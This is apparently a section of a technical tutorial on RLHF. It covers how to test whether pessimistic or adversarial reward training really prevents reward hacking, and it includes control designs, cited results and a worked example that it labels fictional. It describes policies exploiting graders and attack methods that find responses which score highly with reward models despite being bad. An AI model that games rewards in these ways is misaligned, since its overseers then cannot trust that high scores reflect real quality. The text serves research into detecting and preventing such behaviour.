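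The alternatives to pessimism can be very effective. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve school mathematics problems, with a second language model grading the answers. Without regularization, the model learned to exploit the grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. A KL penalty raised the final accuracy to 55.5%, and a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient raised it to 67.8%. The grader stayed the same throughout, so neither improvement involved pessimism.

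### A control for each rival explanation

| Rival explanation | How it could help | Control without an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Keeps the policy near the reference model | Train on the proxy with the same penalty, then sweep its weight |
| Imitation loss | Teaches the policy to copy good responses | Add the same loss to ordinary training |
| Reference responses | Recentre the rewards for each prompt | Subtract the same responses' proxy rewards in ordinary training |
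| Fewer effective steps | The policy stops before it finds the proxy's worst errors | Compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence, and train the adversarial run for longer |
| Smaller reward scale | Slows learning and strengthens any KL penalty | Multiply the proxy by a constant that matches the adversarial reward's spread |
| Checkpoint averaging | Smooths out bad checkpoints | Average the ordinary run's checkpoints in the same way |

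The quickest control is to run the adversarial code with the adversary's learning rate set to zero. This keeps the reward fixed at the proxy and leaves the KL penalty, imitation loss, references and averaging in place. It doesn't reproduce the adversary's side effects on reward scale and the number of effective steps, so those need their own controls.

The compared runs also need the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. In their experiments with human preferences, Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which favours overoptimized policies when that reward comes from the proxy. For AdvPO, they kept a checkpoint with a high reward but no continuous rise in uncertainty. Part of AdvPO's advantage could therefore come from early stopping. Applying the same uncertainty rule to the saved PPO checkpoints would test this without new training.

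### Five designs and what they predict

The table compares what we should see if pessimism causes the robustness with what we should see if something else does.

| Design | Pessimism | KL penalty, imitation loss or reference responses | Fewer steps, smaller rewards or averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary on or off, crossed with regularizer on or off | Adversary helps even without the regularizer | Benefit disappears without the regularizer | Adversary helps, but the matching control helps as much |
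| Comparison at equal KL | Higher gold reward at the same KL | Same gold reward, unless the copied responses are unusually good | Same gold reward, except perhaps with averaging |
| Placebo adversary | Real adversary beats most placebos | Placebos do as well | Placebos do as well |
| Removing comparisons about one kind of response | Policy gives that kind less often | No special change | No special change |
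| Fresh, unregularized policy on the frozen adversarial reward | Quality stays high | Policy overoptimizes | Policy overoptimizes if it trains for long enough |

Xu and colleagues ran the crossed design and trained a fresh policy on PET's frozen reward. Several best-of-$n$ experiments allow comparisons at equal KL. The placebo and the removal of comparisons, described below, are proposals.

#### A placebo adversary

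A placebo changes the proxy by as much as the adversary does, but in a random direction. It is meant to show how much of the benefit comes from disturbing the proxy at all.

In the example with A, B and C, random disturbance alone gives half the improvement if the true rewards are 0.8 for A and −0.2 for C. A policy trained on a random placebo reward then gets an average true reward of 0.27, compared with −0.20 for the policy trained on the proxy and 0.74 for the solved game's policy. Each placebo here is a random point on the edge of the plausible set, drawn using the quadratic approximation and rescaling the ellipse to a circle so that all directions are equally likely. About 47% of these placebos put A above C, so the result from a single one depends heavily on chance and the developer needs several.

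Matching a random change to the adversary's is also harder when the reward model is large. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, AdvPO's adversary can change 4,096 last-layer weights. A random change of the same size, measured by AdvPO's ellipsoid, typically alters the policy's value relative to the references by only 1/64 as much. Making the random change 64 times larger would match the adversary's effect on that value, but the likelihood drop would grow by a factor of roughly 4,096. A random direction is therefore unlikely to match both the adversary's effect on value and its likelihood drop.

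Two other placebos avoid this problem:

- **A decoy target.** Train the adversary with the same preference loss, learning rate and number of steps, but have it lower the rewards of responses from an unrelated model. The decoy adversary gets the same extra training on the same comparisons, without targeting the policy.
- **Shuffled falls.** For each prompt, compute how far the adversary lowers each of the policy's sampled responses, then shuffle those falls among the responses before updating the policy. The average fall and the spread of the falls stay the same. Averaged over shuffles, this is ordinary training on the proxy with added noise, so it tests whether noisier updates explain the result.

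#### Removing comparisons

Suppose C had beaten B in 300 of 400 comparisons. At an allowed drop of 2, the pessimistic policy would always answer C. If we keep only three of the wins and one of the losses, the proxy reward is still 1.10, but the pessimistic policy answers A 94% of the time. A KL penalty, a smaller reward scale or early stopping would each produce the same policy from either dataset.

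With a language model, the developer can:

1. Choose a kind of response that the proxy favours and that the policy gives more often than the baseline does, such as answers with bulleted lists.
2. Remove from the adversary's preference loss every comparison in which only one response has a list. If both have one, the comparison says little about the value of lists.
3. Start from the original proxy and keep the same imitation and reference responses.
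4. In a separate run, remove the same number of comparisons at random.
5. Compare how often the policies from the two runs use lists.

The experiment has to keep the original proxy because refitting it to fewer comparisons could change how it scores lists, which would change even an ordinary policy. The policy's rate of list use should move towards the baseline's rate rather than towards zero, because the adversary can penalize departures from the baseline in either direction. If the baseline uses lists in 20% of answers and the full-data policy uses them in 60%, a pessimistic policy's rate should fall between the two.

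A developer can try this with best-of-$n$ selection before running full policy training. If no retreat occurs, the adversary may be too weak, or its network may be estimating the value of lists from the remaining comparisons. Checking whether the reward for lists fell helps to distinguish these two causes.

### PET with and without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues trained four summarization policies with PPO, two on the proxy reward and two on PET's pessimistic reward. One policy in each pair was trained with a KL penalty and the other without. The table gives each policy's win rate against human-written summaries, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets. Before preference training, the model won 25.6% of the time.

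| Reward | No KL penalty | KL weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 7.2% (192.6) | 40.2% (9.2) |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% (114.0) | 36.0% (11.6) |

The pessimistic reward raises the win rate by 33.6 percentage points without a KL penalty but lowers it by 4.2 points with one. Adding the penalty to the proxy run raises the win rate by 33.0 points. The adversary and the KL penalty therefore act as substitutes, since either prevents the collapse and using both brings no further benefit.

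This is good evidence that PET changed the reward in a way that matters, despite its tiny learning rate. It is much weaker evidence that pessimism was the reason, since ordinary regularization did almost as well. Xu and colleagues attribute the 36.0% to excessive pessimism from the KL penalty, which excludes good policies far from the reference. They may be right, but the 4.8-point fall comes from one run per cell. With 500 test prompts, for instance, sampling alone would give each win rate a standard error of about 2 points.

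#### What PET's theorem covers

PET's theorem covers only best-of-$n$ policies, so it doesn't explain the 40.8%. An exact formula shows how far the PPO policy lies outside it. Rank the base model's responses by any score without ties, so that a random response has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses has density $nu^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from the base model is

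$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n = 64$ this is about 3.2, somewhat tighter than the earlier limit of $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$. A best-of-$n$ policy would need about $10^{50}$ samples to reach a divergence of 114.

So something outside the theorem kept the PPO policy good. Perhaps best-of-64 selection and PPO exploit the same weakness in the proxy, such as a preference for a certain style, and PET corrected it for both. The developer could test this by identifying which response features predict a large fall in reward, then checking whether the collapsed proxy policy's responses have them.

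#### Smaller rewards or fewer steps?

PET's adversary might also have shrunk all the rewards. The KL-penalized runs provide some evidence against this. Under a fixed KL penalty, a smaller reward scale should keep the policy closer to the reference, but the policy trained on the pessimistic reward moved slightly farther from it than the one trained on the proxy (11.6 versus 9.2).

Fewer effective steps are harder to rule out as an explanation. Without a penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward ended at a divergence of 114, which is 59% of the proxy policy's 192.6. The proxy policy may have been much better at 114 than at 192.6. Scoring the proxy policy's intermediate checkpoints would show whether fewer steps explain the result, and so would training longer on the pessimistic reward until that policy also reached 192.6.

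PET's advantage over ordinary regularization is clearer in a direct comparison. When the judge model compared summaries from the two policies, it preferred the unregularized PET policy to the KL-penalized proxy policy 57.2% of the time. Win rates against a third party can hide such a difference. However, Xu and colleagues report only one KL weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed the gap.

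Xu and colleagues also trained models to continue film reviews positively, with a known true reward. The unregularized PET policy scored 98.3 and the KL-penalized proxy policy 91.8. A second seed lowered PET's average to 96.1, which implies that run scored about 93.9, below DPO's average of 95.0. The published comparison includes no unregularized proxy run for this task, so we can't tell whether the task needed a constraint.

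### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

Two best-of-$n$ policies with the same base model and the same $n$ have the same KL divergence from that model, apart from ties, whichever reward is used to pick the response, because the formula for the divergence does not contain the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the pick, and there is no policy training to slow down. A single comparison of two rewards under best-of-$n$ therefore rules out the KL penalty, reward scale and fewer training steps as explanations for a difference between the policies.

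PET does well on this test because its pessimistic reward picked better summaries than the proxy at every $n$ that Xu and colleagues tried. This is better evidence that the ranking improved than the PPO result is. A decoy adversary would show whether any extra training on the same comparisons improves the ranking as much.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a good example of the comparison for policies trained by reinforcement learning, although their method has no adversary. They swept the KL weight and plotted gold reward against KL divergence for each weight. They also added a curve for "reference resets", in which the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty at regular intervals.

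In theory, resets are only a weaker KL penalty. The exact solution after one round is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Making it the new reference and solving again gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds have the same solution as a single penalty of weight $\beta/i$. Yet in training, no fixed weight matched the resets. With a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% for an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% for resets, as judged by the gold reward. (PET's win rates come from a different judge and can't be compared with these.)

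Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient, which shrinks late in each round. They argue that small gradients occur in flat regions of the reward, where slightly changing a response barely affects its score, and that the proxy is more accurate there. In their experiment, the proxy's prediction loss on the policy's own responses fell along with the gradient. They acknowledge that a policy could settle in a region that is flat but wrong.

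This makes the equal-KL design less decisive. A higher gold reward at the same divergence shows that the adversary did more than limit how far the policy moved, but resets also produced that gain without pessimism. The result also shows that an algebraic equivalence can't replace a trained control, because two objectives with the same exact solution can lead to different policies in practice.

#### Two reward models at two KL weights

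Tamber and colleagues trained policies with ordinary reward models and with robust ones, which had been trained to resist altered texts. They used a partial crossed design, with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.02 but no unregularized run. Before policy training, they rescaled each reward model by the mean and standard deviation of its scores for the initial policy, so a simple difference in scale is unlikely to explain the results.

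The robust model's advantage on the judge's scale was 0.07 at the weaker KL penalty and 0.10 at the stronger one. If robustness merely replaced a KL penalty, the advantage should have shrunk as the penalty grew. But the two penalty weights differ only by a factor of two. The policies trained with robust rewards also drifted less from the reference model, so the comparison was not at equal KL.

### What the reference responses did for AdvPO

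Zhang and colleagues tested two partial versions of AdvPO: ordinary PPO with the same reference responses, and AdvPO without them. The table gives full AdvPO's margin over each opponent, which is its win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11 | 57 |
| PPO with references | 10 | 16 |
| AdvPO without references | 6 | 57 |

Adversarial training's advantage over PPO mostly disappears on summaries once PPO has the references too, but almost all of it remains on dialogue. The margins over PPO with references have 95% intervals of about ±11 points on dialogue (200 prompts) and ±19 points on summarization (100 prompts). Neither margin is convincing alone, but pooling the prompts gives a margin of about 12 ± 10 points, so the adversary probably helped somewhat.

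We can estimate the missing comparisons by assuming that preferences between policies follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The next table shows wins and losses as log-odds of beating plain PPO, ignoring ties.

| Policy | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with references | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| AdvPO without references | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| AdvPO | 0.44 | 1.43 |

The estimates for the two partial versions have standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.4, so only the large effects on summaries are clear. On summaries, the references account for about three quarters of AdvPO's advantage, and the adversary seems to add nothing without them.

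In ordinary PPO, the reward is fixed, so the policy can't affect the references' average reward, and subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. If PPO with references really is better than plain PPO, the improvement must therefore come from how training proceeds, not from the references pulling the policy towards good summaries. For example, subtracting a different number for each prompt may make the updates less noisy. Running PPO with each prompt's average proxy reward subtracted would test that explanation without any reference responses.

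In AdvPO, the references also determine which way the adversary moves the reward. Without them, the adversary targets the policy's average embedding itself. Much of that embedding is common to all responses, so the adversary wastes much of its limited budget on lowering all their rewards together. This could explain why removing the references hurt results as much as removing both the references and the adversary.

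AdvPO's uncertainty estimate helped even without this mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues used it to penalize each response separately, the resulting policy beat PPO by 50% to 30% on summaries and by 33.5% to 27% on dialogue. Full AdvPO beat that policy on both tasks, but it also used the references, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of penalizing the average instead of each response.

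### When the penalty works better without the reward

A best-of-$n$ experiment on reasoning problems separates the reward from the penalty more cleanly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers from a three-billion-parameter model and picked one by reward, by a pessimistic penalty alone, or by the two combined.

The penalty, called caution, measures how unfamiliar an answer is. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for answers that the language model wrote to training problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. A large prediction error on a new answer suggests that it is unlike the training answers, so caution lowers its score accordingly. The table gives accuracy at 512 samples.

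| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

All three rules have a KL divergence of about 5.2 from the base model, so the differences can't be explained by one rule staying closer to the base model. The combination is slightly best on GSM8K, but the penalty alone does better on the two harder sets, so adding the reward model's scores made the choices there worse. If pessimism were correcting a useful reward, the combination should work best. The results on the harder sets instead support the explanation that picking typical answers is a good strategy when the reward is bad.

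Caution is also closer to incidental regularization than to pessimism in the sense used here. It trains on answers from the language model and needs no human comparisons beyond those that shaped the reward model's features. If annotators compared one kind of answer 100 times as often, with the same win rate, the penalty should hardly change.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version whose target was a random network instead of the reward model's features. Of these experiments, it is the closest to a placebo, though not a true one, because predicting a random network can also detect unfamiliar text. At the best mixing weight for caution, final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% with caution, 74.9% with the random version and 71.2% with the reward alone. The random version thus gave 38% of the improvement, and its lower accuracy shows that the reward model's features matter.

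In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer in the requested format from 976th to first. It may therefore select partly for format, which matters when a program has to find the final answer in the text. Repeating the comparison using only correctly formatted answers would show how much of the benefit remains.

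### Attacking the frozen reward

Training a fresh, unregularized policy is a good test of a frozen adversarial reward only if that policy can find the reward's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, show that ordinary policy training often doesn't. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy specifically to find responses that the target reward model scores well and a second reward model scores badly. If $r_1$ is the target and $r_2$ the second model, the attacking policy's reward is

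$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\,r_2(x,y)$$

whenever $r_1$ exceeds the average score of the starting model's responses to that prompt. Otherwise the attack receives a much lower reward. The weight $\lambda$ on the second model was between 8 and 12, so the policy gains most by finding responses that $r_2$ considers terrible.

In a simulation with a gold reward, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if the response's target reward was above average and its gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all test prompts, while a policy trained on the target reward for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3%. Many of that policy's responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

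The difference was also large for three published reward models, with people judging whether each attack had really produced a worse response.

| Reward model | Ordinary overoptimization | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The attacks found responses that repeated the prompt, contained gibberish in the middle or had no punctuation. So if a PPO policy stays good on a pessimistic reward, as PET's did, that is only modest evidence that the reward is free of such errors.

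To test PET's reward this way, a developer would freeze it as the target and use an independently trained reward model as $r_2$, or the gold reward in a simulation. The developer would then attack the original proxy with the same effort and the same $r_2$. If PET made the reward broadly safer, attacks should succeed clearly less often against the pessimistic reward. If PET only made the reward smaller, the two rewards should be about equally easy to attack once both are on the same scale.

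The attack can miss errors that $r_1$ and $r_2$ share. It can also find errors that no ordinary policy would reach, so a successful attack doesn't show that the policy from the original run is bad. The result matters most for a method like PET, which offers the frozen reward for further training. For methods whose final product is the policy, fresh adversaries against that policy are the more relevant test.

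Bukharin and colleagues' experiments also suggest that an adversary should help mainly when the policy has moved far from the starting model. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward among responses from the starting model (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among responses from Adv-RM. Penalizing uncertainty near the starting model may therefore add mostly noise, so an equal-KL comparison needs to include policies far from it.

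An attack takes about as much compute as a normal policy run. For an eight-billion-parameter model, it took 192 GPU-hours, compared with 224 to train an ordinary reward model and policy together. Bukharin and colleagues also labelled the strange responses as worse and retrained the reward model on them. With two rounds, the whole process took three times the compute of ordinary training, and policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps. But the new labels add information about strange responses, so this improvement is not evidence for pessimism about the original comparisons.

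### Seeds, tuning and judges

The most informative number in a crossed experiment is the adversary's effect without the regularizer minus its effect with it. If all four cells have the same standard error, the standard error of this difference is twice that of a single cell. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, five seeds per cell give the difference a standard error of 1.8 points. PET's result of 37.8 points is far larger than that, but the differences between its three good policies are not.

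Xu and colleagues reran two of their four cells with a second seed. The KL-penalized proxy policy averaged 40.5% and the unregularized PET policy averaged 41.4%, but two seeds are too few to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues did not publish a rerun of the collapsed proxy policy, whose exact score probably depends heavily on when training stopped.

Repeat runs should use new seeds for both the reward model and the policy, because each reward model has its own errors for an adversary to correct. For one model size, Ackermann and colleagues repeated their whole process, from initial fine-tuning to the final policy, three times. Their gradient penalty had its largest advantage with the weaker reward models, while reference resets did slightly better with the strongest, so an experiment with a single reward model could have supported either method.

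In the same study, Ackermann and colleagues tuned every regularizer equally, searching a grid of strengths for each one at every model size. At three billion parameters, the win rate was 44.2% with no regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty therefore gained 6.4 points over the KL penalty, and comparing it only with the unregularized run would have more than doubled its apparent benefit. Bukharin and colleagues also tried three settings each for their own method, an ensemble with an uncertainty penalty and a rival form of reward-model training. In AdvPO's main comparison, however, the adversary's radius had four candidate values while the KL weight was fixed at 0.05.

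Judge models introduce their own errors. Zhang and colleagues, Tamber and colleagues, and Bukharin and colleagues all showed their judge models each pair of answers in both orders. This corrects for a preference for one position, but not for a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on general instructions, the same small GPT model supplied the preference labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited its biases could score well with both the reward model and the judge.

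Strange responses are especially hard for judge models to evaluate. On the Llama-Nemotron attacks, people who didn't know which method had produced each response confirmed 83% as successful, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. In an experiment meant to detect overoptimization, a judge like Llama 405B could miss most of the damage in the run without an adversary, so the adversary would seem to have made no difference.

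## Reading the checks together: from symptoms to diagnosis

Retraining without the adversary or the KL penalty gives the strongest evidence about why a policy is robust, but each run takes as much compute as the original. Checks that take about a hundredth of that compute often settle the question, so a developer should start with those and continue only while no check has contradicted the claim of pessimism.

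### Order, cost and when to stop

RLHF spends most of its time generating responses. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts the share at more than 68.4%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) at 60–70%. The share is higher with long answers. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, generation took 81% of a typical step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Checks that reuse saved responses therefore take little time. In the experiments for *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the training program saved validation responses every 10 steps but model weights only every 50. Saving responses more often than policy weights also suits an adversarial run, because scoring an old policy under a new reward requires only the policy's text, though the adversary's weights do have to be saved.

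The figures below are rough compute estimates for a run with 1,000 steps, 512 responses per step and 20,000 preference comparisons. They assume that generation takes two thirds of the time and reward scoring a tenth.

| Check | Cost, as a share of the training run | Stop early if |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood drop and fall in reward relative to the baseline | 1–2% | The drop is clearly over the threshold, or the fall is close to zero |
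| Saved policies scored under saved rewards | 1% | The policies cycle |
| Gold scoring | 10% | The policy is worse than the baseline, or the adversarial value is above the gold value |
| Fresh best responses | 5% per adversary, plus 10% for the policy's gain under a KL penalty | One plausible adversary finds a large gain |
| Retraining ablations | 100% per run | A control without the adversary does as well |

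The table omits two sources of extra training. Retraining the proxy 20 times to set the likelihood threshold takes about half a training run, but the threshold can be reused for every later run on the same data. If the production run used human labels, the gold-reward simulation also requires a separate training run.

The gold-scoring figure follows the schedule in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), where the policy answers 500 prompts every 10 steps. Over 1,000 steps, that is 50,000 responses, about a tenth as many as training generates.

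Searches for best responses can take far less compute for small networks. Grnarova and colleagues used 150 search steps to evaluate image generators trained for 200,000 steps. A search that short would probably find very little in a pretrained reward model. Ablations tend to take more compute than planned. The reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts.

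A failed check usually ends the process, because the later checks would only describe a run that needs changing. After a pass, the number of further checks needed depends on the claim. A developer who only wants a good policy can stop after gold scoring. Someone who claims that the game was solved needs the fresh best responses, and only someone who claims that pessimism caused the robustness needs the ablations.

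### From readings to diagnoses

| Readings | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Drop within the threshold; clear fall in reward, larger where comparisons are scarce; small gap from a search that works; gold value above adversarial value | Solved game | Run ablations to find out whether pessimism made the policy robust |
| Drop and fall both near zero; good gold value with the KL penalty, collapse without it | Toothless adversary masked by the KL penalty | Check the adversary's learning rate and whether the code sums or averages the loss, then strengthen the adversary |
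| Drop over the threshold; policy close to the baseline; adversarial value near zero | Vacuous adversary | Raise the weight on the preference loss; check the baseline and the bound on rewards |
| Old policies beat new ones at regular intervals; large gap for the last policy, small for a mixture | Cycling with a good average | Serve or distil the mixture, or change the updates |
| Small gap, but the search also finds little against a policy with a known weakness | Weak search; true gap unknown | Add starting points, steps and a second kind of search |
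| Small gap from a search that works, but gold value below adversarial value | Solved game whose plausible set excludes the true reward | Widen the set if the gold reward's drop is over the limit; otherwise change the reward model |
| Good gold value; removing comparisons doesn't change the policy; a control without the adversary does as well | Good policy with no sign of pessimism | Keep the policy, drop the claim and consider the simpler method |
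| Gap steady but well above zero; policy gives nearly the same answer every time | Collapsed policy | Restore variety in the responses, then measure again |

The last pattern has a precedent in image generation. Grnarova and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits that ended up producing only one digit. The duality gap flattened, as it would at convergence, but never reached zero.

#### A solved game or a weak search

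Sidheekh and colleagues note that computing the gap exactly is NP-hard when the players are neural networks. A small estimate therefore always needs evidence that the search works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for a similar problem, in which an attacker searches for small changes to an input that fool a classifier. The evaluator modifies the classifier so that such a change certainly exists, then runs the same attack again. If the attack doesn't find one, its failure against the original classifier is little evidence that the classifier is robust.

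For a language model, a developer can test the search for pessimistic reward functions by replacing a tenth of the policy's responses with responses from a policy trained only on the proxy. Suppose a plausible reward function from an earlier search lowers the altered policy's value by 0.3. If a new search finds only a much smaller drop, it is too weak. This test is harder to pass than one using the proxy-trained policy alone, because nine tenths of the responses are unchanged.

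The search should also improve when it is allowed larger changes or more steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that attacks succeed more often as the permitted change grows, and that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes an evaluation that failed the second check, because the defence seemed more accurate under a 100-step attack than under a one-step attack. For a reward search, the quadratic approximation predicts that quadrupling the allowed likelihood drop should double the largest possible fall in the policy's value.

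Timbers and colleagues add that the amount of training an opponent needs is informative. Two policies with the same estimated gap may differ greatly in how hard their weaknesses are to find.

#### An excluded true reward or a faulty gold model

A gold value below the adversarial value can also come from errors in the gold model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores of a group of reward models aren't enough to detect an error they all share. If a feature of a response raises every score, the scores are the same whether the feature improves quality or exploits a shared error.

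An outside measure is therefore necessary, but one may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab also show that independent noise in a single gold model looks exactly like an error shared by all the other models. A second gold model can separate the two cases only if its errors are independent of the first's. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 response pairs, while two judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on about 86%. The gold models have different base models but belong to the same Skywork series, so some of their extra agreement may come from shared training. The unrelated judges are a better check, and for mathematics or code, a program that verifies the answer is better still.

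#### A good score without pessimism about the reward

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates how little can be concluded from a good score. An adversarial actor–critic method taught a simulated robot to hop well even from wrong rewards. The paper attributes this to pessimism combined with narrow data, because the method avoided situations absent from the recordings, which contained mostly sensible behaviour. Pessimism mattered, but it can't have worked by correcting small errors in a useful reward.

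A developer can test for this by shuffling the preference labels and repeating the whole run, with the imitation and reference responses unchanged. If the gold value stays nearly as high, the preferences and the pessimism about them contributed almost nothing.

Removing the KL penalty can also mislead if another constraint remains. In *ODIN* (2024), the KL penalty had only a marginal effect once the rewards were clipped. If a policy remains good without a KL penalty, clipping may therefore be the reason, so the ablation should include a run with both turned off.

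### A fictional run, from first impression to diagnosis

This example run is fictional, with numbers chosen to be consistent with one another and with the quadratic approximation. A developer tests a training recipe in a simulation, using a gold model with the same architecture as the proxy. The developer has 20,000 training comparisons and 40,000 held-out ones. Retrained proxies give a threshold of 0.006 for the likelihood drop per comparison, and the developer sets the game's limit at 0.005 to leave room for sampling noise. The baseline is the model before preference training. The configuration file sets the KL weight to 0.05 and the preference-loss weight to 10.

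The result looks robust. The policy's gold value climbs to about 0.9 by step 400 and is still 0.88 at step 1,000, with no sign of overoptimization.

The logged likelihood drop is only 0.00005, so the adversarial reward fits the data. But the adversary has lowered the policy's value by just 0.12, from 1.60 under the proxy to 1.48. Near the proxy, a best response should lower the value by about twice the product of the weight and the likelihood drop. Here the weight is 10, and the value fell by about 250 times that product, which suggests too little training.

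The developer then duplicates every comparison in a batch, and the loss doubles. This shows that the code sums the loss over each batch of 128 instead of averaging it, so the real weight on the mean loss is 1,280. With that weight, the ratio is about 2. The adversary has trained for long enough, but the preference loss keeps it almost fixed.

Later saved policies beat earlier ones under every saved reward, so there is no sign of a cycle. This is weak evidence against a cycle, since the saved rewards are almost identical.

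Gold scoring gives a value of 0.88, well below the adversarial value of 1.48. The gold reward fits the held-out comparisons better than the proxy does, so the adversary could have chosen it within the limit and lowered the value by at least 0.60. Training therefore did not solve the game with the intended limit.

**Fresh adversaries.** The developer could stop, but this run is a useful test of the search, because a search that finds a gain below 0.60 must be too weak. The best of five fresh adversaries finds a gain of 1.08, so the policy's worst case is 0.40.

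Two ablations indicate that the KL penalty, rather than the adversary, kept the gold value high. The final gold value is 0.87 with the adversary frozen and the KL penalty kept, but −0.58 with the adversary kept and the KL penalty removed.

#### A stronger adversary

The developer corrects the code so that the weight is actually 10. The drop is now 0.0115, almost twice the threshold, and the policy has moved back towards the baseline, with a gold value of 0.28. The adversary has gone from toothless to vacuous, and the logged readings are enough to reject the run.

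Weights of 128, 64 and 32 give drops of 0.0012, 0.0049 and 0.0093. The developer chooses 64, which keeps the drop just below the allowed maximum, and repeats every check.

| Reading | Weight 1,280 | Weight 10 | Weight 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood drop per comparison | 0.00005 | 0.0115 | 0.0049 |
| Proxy value | 1.60 | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| Fall caused by the adversary | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial value | 1.48 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
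| Gold value | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| Worst case found by fresh adversaries | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Adversary's gain | 1.08 | reward over the limit | 0.01 |
| Policy's gain | 0.03 | not measured | 0.04 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 12 | 2 | 11 |

At a weight of 64, the game is close to solved. The held-out drop has an interval of ±0.001, which lies entirely below the threshold. The adversarial value is now below the gold value, as it should be. Saved policies show no cycle, this time under rewards that differ substantially. The duality gap is 0.05, compared with a worst-case improvement of 0.42, and it comes from the same search that found a gain of 1.08 in the first run.

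The cause of the higher gold value is still unexplained. The two policies are about equally far from the reference model, so the new one's advantage doesn't come from staying closer. The developer trains three seeds of each combination and compares the average final gold values.

| Adversary | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | −0.70 |
| Weight 1,280 | 0.88 | −0.58 |
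| Weight 64 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

The stronger adversary adds 0.28 with the KL penalty and 1.65 without it, so it can prevent the collapse on its own. A decoy adversary, trained against an unrelated model's responses, reaches only 0.92 with the KL penalty, so extra training on the comparisons explains little of the gain.

Finally, the developer removes the comparisons in which only one response has a bulleted list. The policy's use of lists falls from 45% to 28%, towards the baseline's 20%, whereas removing the same number of comparisons at random leaves it at 44%. At a weight of 1,280, neither removal changes the policy. The developer can now reasonably credit pessimism at a weight of 64. Whether the KL penalty adds anything further is less certain, because gold values without it vary by about 0.15 between seeds.

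### What to disclose

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives researchers a checklist for claims about robust classifiers, and warns them not to follow it mindlessly. A claim of pessimism needs a list of its own. A paper or internal report should state:

- **The game.** Give the reward class, the likelihood limit or weight, the number of comparisons, and whether the code sums or averages the loss. If the adversary pays for something other than poor likelihood, say what. In Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, it pays for changing the proxy's reward differences.
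- **The baseline**, including its sampling temperature. Xu and colleagues sampled their reference policy at 0.1 and the base policy for best-of-$n$ at 0.7.
- **Every other constraint**, such as a KL penalty, imitation loss, reward clipping or early stopping.
- **The adversary's fit and strength.** Report the held-out likelihood drop, the threshold and how it was set, and the fall in the policy's value relative to the baseline.
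- **The policy released.** Say whether it is the last checkpoint, a selected one or a mixture. Kang and Oh's algorithm returns the average over all rounds, so its guarantee doesn't cover the last policy alone.
- **Both halves of the duality gap**, with the search's starting points, number of steps and result on a policy with a known weakness.
- **The whole gold curve**, the gold model's family, and every decision that used its scores.
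- **The controls**, at least one of them with the same constraints and no adversary, along with the tuning effort for each method, the number of seeds and any failed runs.
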